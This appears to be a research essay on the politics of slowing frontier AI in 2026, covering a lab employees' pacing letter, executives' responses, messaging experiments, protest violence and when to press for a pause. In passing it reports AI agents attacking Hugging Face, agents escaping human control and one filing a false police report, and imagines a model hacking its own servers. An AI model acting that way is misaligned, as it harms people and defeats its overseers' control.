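On 4 September 2026, legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on AI companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, and to work together until progress on alignment had clearly overtaken the race for capabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei published his own call for pacing. The legislators' demand evidently hadn't made him less willing to cooperate, though nothing shows that it persuaded him.

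The division of labour works only if AI researchers can tell the campaigners from the safety community. Legislators and protesters often borrow the community's arguments, and a safety organisation would struggle to deny any connection with a campaign built on its research. Outsiders also choose their own demands, so a safety researcher can't expect opponents of data centres to exempt one that would be used for alignment research.

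### What the employees asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might need the option of buying time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

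They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they set no capability threshold, date or limit on computing power. This is a much smaller request than the one in the 2023 pause letter.

The letter's signatories were more impressive than its request. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed the letter. It later reached 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

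In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes a count of signatures on the first day, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the staff at these companies had not signed. Many of them may never have seen the letter, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so this doesn't show that 96% were opposed. But the letter doesn't measure staff opinion the way a survey would. Support was strongest at Anthropic, which already employed many people who worried about AI, and Musk's company was absent.

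The people who did sign wanted different things, as The Decoder observed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic thought there was about a 40% chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that people had to slow down together to survive. Another OpenAI employee signed while opposing any stop. In a discussion that thezvi collected that August in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That could delay a dangerous capability by years if automated research would otherwise become as fast as these signatories expect, but it falls far short of the halt MIRI wants.

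The letter attracted this breadth of support because the organisers asked for preparation instead of action, avoided the word "pause", and didn't mention extinction. thezvi considers this the right trade-off, since a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important names. Nate Soares of MIRI called it soft-pedalling. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. It would look bad, he argued, for the engineers to begin by praising the better commutes it could bring.

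Soares severely criticised people who had just moved towards his position. If these people take offence easily, campaigners are most likely to lose their goodwill by criticising them at this point.

### What Amodei and his rivals said in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI capabilities. He did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

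1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything by itself. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its promises. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

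*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his main competitors agreed within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) records his promise that OpenAI would have evaluators with the same access. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Hassabis's answer was the most guarded, and Musk's contained no commitment.

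Berkowitz reports that other influential people in Silicon Valley, including the investor and former Trump official David Sacks, objected that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies from competition. Four days after the essay, the Associated Press's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described an industry split over a coordinated slowdown.

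Some researchers thought the companies were asking for too little. thezvi quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, who had argued in the summer that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier company. Irving thought the danger was now great enough to make stopping alone rational, and that each person or company that stopped would make it easier for the next. The letter's signatories had said the opposite about competitive pressure. Irving's view depends on rivals treating a pause as an example to follow, but in the record so far they have mostly treated it as a chance to catch up.

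### Did the campaigns bring them round?

By July 2026, the developers had seen more than three years of public warnings, including the pause letter, Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt, MIRI's shift to campaigning, and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The developers' chief scientists still signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down, which suggests that campaigning does not make enemies of AI researchers as reliably as Byrnes feared.

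It is harder to show that the campaigns helped. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He does not credit the campaigners. He still thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that mattered. In his view, the campaigners asked for the wrong thing at the time, and later events made a similar request reasonable.

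Amodei's account may leave out influences that he didn't notice or would rather not admit. He had been discussing the danger with Yudkowsky since at least 2013, long before a mass campaign existed. Early arguments about alignment probably made him more likely to react strongly to the attack on Hugging Face. But much of that influence came from private conversations and technical arguments, so his reaction is weak evidence that letters and protests work.

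Public pressure also affected when the companies spoke up. Berkowitz notes that they did so 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had just realised that they could win support by cracking down on AI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how the companies' own founders and chief scientists had taken up a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording of the July letter. Campaigners had made the subject familiar, though the companies then used gentler language.

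Those gentler words may be a sign of lost goodwill, since people who avoid saying "pause" presumably expect it to put somebody off. Developers might have cooperated sooner if nobody had asked them to pause in 2023, but only if they had taken the danger seriously before the incidents that Amodei says convinced him.

### Whether the companies mean it

The companies had good reasons to support pacing. The government was already interfering with their releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies might well prefer an orderly system that they had helped to design.

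Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most detailed case against trusting Amodei. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and his proposals would require its competitors to do testing that Anthropic already did. Nor was Amodei worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November with the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

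Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. If the company's backers pay the evaluators well, the evaluators depend on the people they are judging. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report give this doubt some support, although METR still reached and published a conclusion.

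The companies' earlier promises are another reason for doubt. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that each had said it would pause or stop development if the danger reached a certain level. He thought the danger had now reached that level, and told them to keep their word. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

However, some of their later decisions did involve some sacrifice. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although it may also have had financial reasons. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a direct response to Sacks's dare. But the delay was small, and Anthropic announced it eleven days after the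 share sale, when it could no longer reduce the amount raised.

Self-interest also weakens the case for pacing less than it seems to. A rule that forces careless companies to do what Anthropic already does would make them safer, even if Anthropic proposed it to gain an advantage. Campaigners need companies to accept restrictions and use safety research, and a selfish company can do both. But its support, like BP's promises about low-carbon energy, will last only as long as its interests stay the same.

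Karpf's main complaint is that companies would be regulating themselves, which a law could fix. Amodei moved toward this in November by asking for legislation that would let the government block risky training, and the SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals as soon as they constrain it, but nobody can check that until one of the bills in Congress becomes law.

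## Credibility with the public and with governments

Companies may support restraint only while it suits them, so a lasting delay probably depends on governments. Few officials or voters can check the technical arguments themselves, so most have to judge whether the people warning them are believable. A campaign can lose their trust if its warnings seem not to come true, its arguments look exaggerated or insincere, or its supporters become offensive or violent.

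### When the disaster doesn't come

People learn from earlier warnings how seriously to take new ones. About three quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, holding other factors constant. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. The harm from extra false alarms roughly cancelled out the benefit of extra warning time, so the service probably couldn't have saved lives just by warning more readily.

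This is fairly strong evidence because it is based on casualties rather than on whether people say they would take shelter. It doesn't show directly that anyone ignored a siren, and areas with many false alarms might differ in ways the model didn't include. The effect is also much smaller than it would be if people ignored warnings altogether.

Officials who act on a false alarm can lose their jobs. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. Several hundred of them developed a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The episode didn't permanently deter the government, which ran a large vaccination programme against another swine flu in 2009.

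Tornado warnings are easy to score, because within an hour or so everyone knows whether the tornado came. A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe isn't refuted when a year passes without one. Suppose a listener is undecided between a campaigner, who says the chance of catastrophe is c each year, and a sceptic, who says it is zero. If the campaigner is right, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − c)^n. If the sceptic is right, it is 1. By Bayes' rule, a listener who started at even odds should afterwards believe the campaigner with probability

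(1 − c)^n / ((1 − c)^n + 1).

| Campaigner's yearly chance of catastrophe | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

Three years without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's belief in a 1% yearly risk, but they are strong evidence against a campaigner's claim that the yearly risk is 50%. They are no evidence against a conditional claim like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because nobody has yet built the AI they mean. Forecasts of when someone will build it can still fail, and the AI Futures Project has had to change its dates several times.

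People often hear a warning about a possible disaster as a prediction that it will happen. The 2023 pause letter didn't predict that a model more powerful than GPT-4 would cause a disaster, but anyone who remembers only that famous scientists were frightened could easily conclude they were wrong. A warning can also look like a false alarm when people prevent the disaster. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 1 January 2000, little went wrong that day, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

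Warnings of extinction also cannot build credibility by coming true, because nobody would survive to see it. The public can judge the people who give them only by their smaller predictions. Campaigners had said for years that AI agents might escape their restrictions and deceive people, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly confirmed this. The attack was a chance to find out how much one such confirmation adds to campaigners' credibility.

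### What warnings of catastrophe do to listeners

The consulting firm Engagious tested messages about AI that summer on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in late July the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with quotations from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the quotations with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

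The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it's unclear how much the story contributed. If the result holds up, campaigners may gain more from explaining one real incident than from collecting more signatures from famous people.

The largest experiments tested newspaper headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.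 On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

So the warnings worked a little. They also didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, which critics of the extinction argument had feared. Participants rated those harms as more likely than extinction regardless of which headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether people trusted whoever gave the warning, though that outcome matters most for goodwill.

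A longer argument can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about AI. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But an audience with a starting median of 50% is very different from the electorate, and opinions given straight after a talk may not last.

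Messages about extinction do much worse in experiments that measure willingness to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, then children, with extinction last. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did make Americans care about nuclear war, which the researchers attribute to people having already seen cities destroyed. The reaction to the Hugging Face story fits that explanation.

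Their method forces people to rank messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages persuaded people slightly, had no effect or put them off. In a better-designed British trial from March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

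The same essay cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The drop probably reflects a difference in wording rather than a public tired of false alarms. Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60% across several polls, and Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found most Americans concerned about human survival.

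Politicians seem easier to persuade with the extinction argument than voters are. According to the essay, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. A politician who spends an hour in a private meeting is more like the Harvard audience than like someone glancing at a headline.

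### Choosing arguments because they work

Engagious first tried the message that AI was making people dumber. It did badly because users didn't think this was true of themselves, so the second script said AI was dehumanizing, and it scored much better. Political campaigns choose messages this way all the time. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI companies and sells courses about AI, complains about the practice in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely believe AI may cause extinction, though he disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI, and he expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because those test well.

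People who learn that a campaigner chose an argument for its effect have a reason to discount everything else the campaigner says, including what the campaigner believes. None of the experiments above tested whether they do. A rough comparison is the 2009 theft of emails in which climate scientists seemed to discuss making their data look more convincing. Several inquiries cleared them of fraud, but trust in climate scientists fell in the United States, mainly among people who were conservative or strongly individualistic. If AI is similar, a campaign that exaggerates would lose the people it needs for support in both parties.

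Borrowed arguments can also fail sooner than the original one. A prediction of mass unemployment can be checked against new figures every month, and American unemployment was only 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues found jobs to be the strongest theme. Ng claims that some companies blamed AI for layoffs caused by hiring too many people during the pandemic. A campaigner who repeated those companies' explanations could look foolish within a year.

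Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who worries about both jobs and extinction can reasonably begin with jobs, as long as the claim is accurate and they would defend it even if it tested badly. Ng's objection has more force against groups that took up electricity bills only after extinction did badly in surveys. Safety groups also have less control over their message than they used to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described in April how these groups, after a decade of spending aimed at elite institutions, had turned to online creators to reach the public. Creators need viewers and can easily attract them by exaggerating.

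### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Most people who worry about AI never block a road, but they may still lose credibility when other people block one. The public might think everyone who warns about AI is a fanatic. Or radical protesters might make everyone else look sensible by comparison, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how one group's radical tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood on meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The radical tactics cut average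 support for the first group from 3.94 to 2.99 but raised support for the second from 5.01 to 5.25. In the other experiment, about climate groups, they raised support for the peaceful group from 69 to 73, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 49 to 53. The gain in support for the peaceful group was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

Radical aims had a different effect from radical tactics. When the first animal rights group wanted to end all use of animals for food, rather than improve conditions on farms, support for it fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss from radical tactics. The extreme aim had no clear effect on support for the peaceful group. By analogy, MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt might make MIRI less popular without much helping or hurting people who only want pacing. The analogy is loose, because far more people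 would accept a halt to some AI research than would give up animal products.

Real protests have given similar results. Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Among 1,415 people surveyed before and after, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt showed British adults a random sample of 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests. The preliminary effects on opinion were mixed but mostly favourable.

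Other experiments found no benefit from extreme protest. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure made people less willing to join the movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. These losses grew as the protests became more extreme, and a more moderate group gained nothing. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protest damaged the activists' reputation but not the wider cause.

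The researchers mostly agree that extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them, but they disagree about how those tactics affect other groups. Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about a moderate group months after a radical one may remember only that activists of that sort are dangerous. Simpson and colleagues also warn that a movement's opponents can deliberately link its moderates to its radicals, which is roughly what happened to AI campaigners in 2026.

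### Violence and threats, 2025–2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told the police that a man was threatening to murder people at its offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that the man had helped found Stop AI, a small group that protested against OpenAI. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

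A more serious attack came at about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Security staff put out the fire. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. They also charged him with attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty. More information about his mental health came out in July, at a court appearance to schedule his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

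Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, use police records to describe several other threats. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was going to be killed. There was no violence and no arrest. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are spending millions of dollars to protect their executives.

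Campaign groups condemned the April attack at once. The president of the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages over about two years on an online forum run by PauseAI, an international protest group. In one he wrote "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. PauseAI said that none of his posts explicitly called for violence and that he had never had a role in the group. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when told it would.

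PauseAI had also separated itself from lawbreakers well before the attack. Holly Elmore, who runs its American counterpart, told Goldman that she had expelled the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to commit civil disobedience.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued that hearing that extinction is imminent can radicalise anxious young people, even if nobody tells them to attack anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He recommended engaging with these groups, because people whose concerns are ignored may become more resentful.

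Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible. A campaign that tells millions of people they are about to die will reach a few who are unstable, however carefully it words the message. Groups can make violence less likely by moderating their forums and by pointing out that violence wouldn't work, since thousands of other people would go on building AI if one executive died, but they can't eliminate the risk. Warnings about climate change or abortion carry the same risk, and few people think that is a reason to withhold a sincere warning.

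The attacks had no obvious effect on opinion about AI. Results in the polls described earlier hardly changed between early 2026 and September, both on whether AI would do more harm than good and on whether it was advancing too fast. Pollsters asked about AI rather than the people campaigning against it, so trust in the campaigners could have fallen without the polls showing it. The attack also didn't stop AI companies' employees from cooperating. Many signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter three and a half months later, and Altman himself endorsed pacing in September.

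### "Doomers", regulatory capture and the midterms

Opponents attack campaigners' motives in two main ways. Some call them doomers, people who believe in extinction more or less as a religion. Weiss-Blatt makes this charge against a 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc*, accusing it of hiding its speakers' wildest opinions from a mainstream audience. Others allege regulatory capture, as David Sacks did when the companies called for pacing. Ng similarly writes that big AI companies describe AI as dangerous to block free, openly shared models that compete with theirs.

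The charge of exaggerating for profit doesn't fit well with the charge of sincere fanaticism. But an opponent can use the first against Amodei and the second against Yudkowsky, and a campaign that works with both men is open to both. Taking money from AI companies makes the capture charge more convincing, but a campaign that refuses it has much less to spend.

The money in the 2026 elections was very uneven. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a $125 million super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. So even the better-known safety group depended heavily on an AI company.

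The industry's groups nevertheless did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI hadn't decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Election groups often support candidates who would win anyway, and one that backed mostly Democrats in 2026 would have done well whatever it said about AI.

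The result is still evidence against the idea that politicians now ignore people who warn about AI. A legislator can support a strict AI bill with less fear that industry money will end their career. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). After more than three years of alarm, politicians were evidently still willing to discuss AI, though much of what candidates said was about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

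Campaigners take a risk if they win support mainly from one party. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and work, and observed that AI was not yet strongly polarizing. By September, however, American Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that the risks were very serious. If campaigners become part of the Democratic coalition, they may lose much of their influence when Republicans next win an election. Engagious found that conservatives were more willing, if grudgingly, to accept specific rules, such as tests and incident reports, than "more regulation" in general.

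### Allies who are angry about something else

PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and opponents of a data centre need to persuade only one council. But local complaints clearly still motivate far more people than fear of extinction does.

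Under the essay's proposal, public concern would make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts would turn that pressure into workable rules. Its main precedent is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British girl who died after seeing harmful posts on Instagram. The campaign began with one kind of content and contributed to the Online Safety Act, a broad law that regulators can extend to new harms. For AI, the hope is that a campaign about chatbots and children would lead to testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which would also help against a dangerous frontier model. This overlap is, by the essay's own account, its least proven claim.

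One recent alliance has stayed focused on frontier AI. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and another organisation sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with agents that escaped human control, including one that allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The suit also weakens the charge of capture, at least against these groups, because they want a court to restrain every large developer at once. But four organisations with lawyers can agree on a text much more easily than thousands of angry residents can.

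Resentment of rich technology owners might hold a wider coalition together. *UK Compass*, a British survey, found that "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only argument it tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing party Reform UK. Such resentment is useful to people like Hibbard, who feared that a few rich people would own an obedient machine. It is less useful to people who fear that the machine would disobey, since dividing a dangerous project among more owners, or giving it to the state, wouldn't make it safe.

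The biggest risk of distortion is in the coalition's demands. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face attack, catastrophe, and finally a list of policies. The policies are government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local say over data centres. Participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes the list a good basis for an alliance. But almost none of the policies would delay an American frontier model. Export controls mainly slow Chinese companies, and local decisions about data centres would take years to have an effect. Campaigners who wanted to limit how fast capabilities grow would have to ask their allies to support something most of them didn't join for.

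## Whether to press for delay now or later

Political capital is a group's limited ability to obtain policies that others find burdensome. A campaign that can ask for only a few such policies has to decide when to ask for a delay. People worried about AI disagree about the timing. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but couldn't agree on what "pause" meant, whether a pause was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

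### Carl Shulman's case for waiting

The researcher Carl Shulman argued against an early pause in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He hadn't supported the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but he supported a statement published two months later that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Shulman judges a pause mainly by what would happen during it. He expects progress to become far faster once AI can automate the work of improving AI. At about the same time, AI may become capable of taking over or of undermining nuclear deterrence. A developer at that stage might have two months to align a system that could be hacking the servers it runs on. Six months instead of two could make an enormous difference. A six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved much less, because the models were weaker and progress was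 slower.

He also expected politicians to be much more willing to act once they had clear evidence of what AI could do. On this view, a later delay would be both more valuable and easier to win.

Another problem with a voluntary pause is that only some developers would join it. If only the companies whose leaders worried about extinction had stopped, the least worried companies would have gained influence. Countries that stayed out would have gained too, especially since the letter covered training large models but not building chip factories and data centres. Shulman wants the leading developer to have a comfortable lead when AI begins to automate research, so that it has time for six or twelve months of extra safety work. An early pause could use up that lead.

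Shulman's last argument is about political capital. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people who worry about AI should look for measures that add a lot of safety and hardly bother anyone else. A six-month moratorium does poorly by that standard, because it infuriates people who want the benefits of AI soon and may not add much safety. Shulman agreed and put a pause "quite far down the list" of things he would ask policymakers for. He would rather ask for intense work on alignment, and for governments to be able to supervise companies and limit disastrous corner-cutting.

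Shulman was more favourable to a binding agreement supported by all the great powers, calling it "much more suitable". Holly Elmore of PauseAI says he later told her he had meant that unilateral pauses would be bad. Her group doesn't advocate those. But in the interview he also said that any willingness to pause would have far more effect later, and that applies equally to a treaty and a voluntary pause.

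One of his examples, President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs, lasted less than fifteen months. He was enthusiastic about it because it slowed progress only a little and let the government intervene later, but a measure that bothers few people may not have many defenders.

### What pause advocates reply

Elmore thinks that trying to time a pause is "too galaxy-brained", meaning too clever for its own good. People need years to get used to an idea, so anyone who wants a pause, even a later one, has to start asking for it now. She rejects the claim that society will get only one chance to pause, and expects a pause to become more popular as more people hear of the idea.

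An organiser at PauseAI makes a related argument in *Explaining the Joke*. Running a protest, persuading strangers and stopping volunteers from quarrelling all take practice, so a movement can't begin on the day it is needed. The essay also points out that AI companies gain power while campaigners wait. Fossil fuels, for example, would have been much easier to phase out earlier. Nobody can switch them off today, because the whole economy depends on them and energy companies lobby against even modest restrictions.

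This is a good answer to Shulman, who expects the politics to get easier. The evidence of danger may well grow, but so will the number of businesses that rely on AI and the money available to fight restrictions. The industry's spending on the 2026 elections was an early sign of this.

Both sides expect warning events to matter a great deal. A warning event is a visible AI failure that changes how seriously people take the risk. Elmore thinks one will help a pause mainly if people already know that a pause could have prevented it. *Explaining the Joke* says PauseAI's task is to "carve out the riverbed in preparation for the coming flood". The history of nuclear power provides some support for this. Germany, which already had a long-established movement against reactors when the Fukushima disaster happened, closed its reactors afterwards, while France kept almost all of its own.

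Opponents of a pause can prepare too. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, many politicians would conclude that the country needed better AI to defend itself. An incident that officials could blame on China would be even less likely to slow AI development. An incident would help the case for a pause only if it convinced people that the AI itself was the danger.

The essay also imagines an enforced international pause that lasts only five minutes. The pause itself would be useless, but to get it, governments would have had to negotiate a treaty, set up monitoring and agree to give up some sovereignty, and voters would have had to care enough to make them do it. Those arrangements would make a longer pause possible. The argument applies only to a pause that governments enforce, which is also the kind Shulman likes best. It doesn't show that a campaign has to ask for an immediate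 pause, since governments could build the same arrangements to prepare for a later one.

One reader suggested to Elmore that campaigners could build the movement and draft the laws now, but ask for a pause that starts only when AI crosses some threshold. She replied that no one can reliably time a request. That is a strong objection to setting a date for the pause. The methods behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. If every date in that range were equally likely, a four-month pause fixed in advance would have only about a one in four chance of including the right one. A threshold removes the need to guess the date, but someone still has to notice when AI has crossed it.

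### Comparing an early delay with a later one

Suppose a campaign now has a 10% chance of winning a six-month delay, and that each of those months is worth 1 unit. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.6 units. A later delay would last only four months, but each would be worth 10 units because AI would be automating its own research, which makes 40 units in all. If campaigning now changes the chance of the later delay by d, the total effect is

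0.6 + 40d.

If d is −1.5 percentage points, the campaign gains nothing. If d is +1.5 points, the gain doubles to 1.2 units. The result depends heavily on how much more valuable the later months are:

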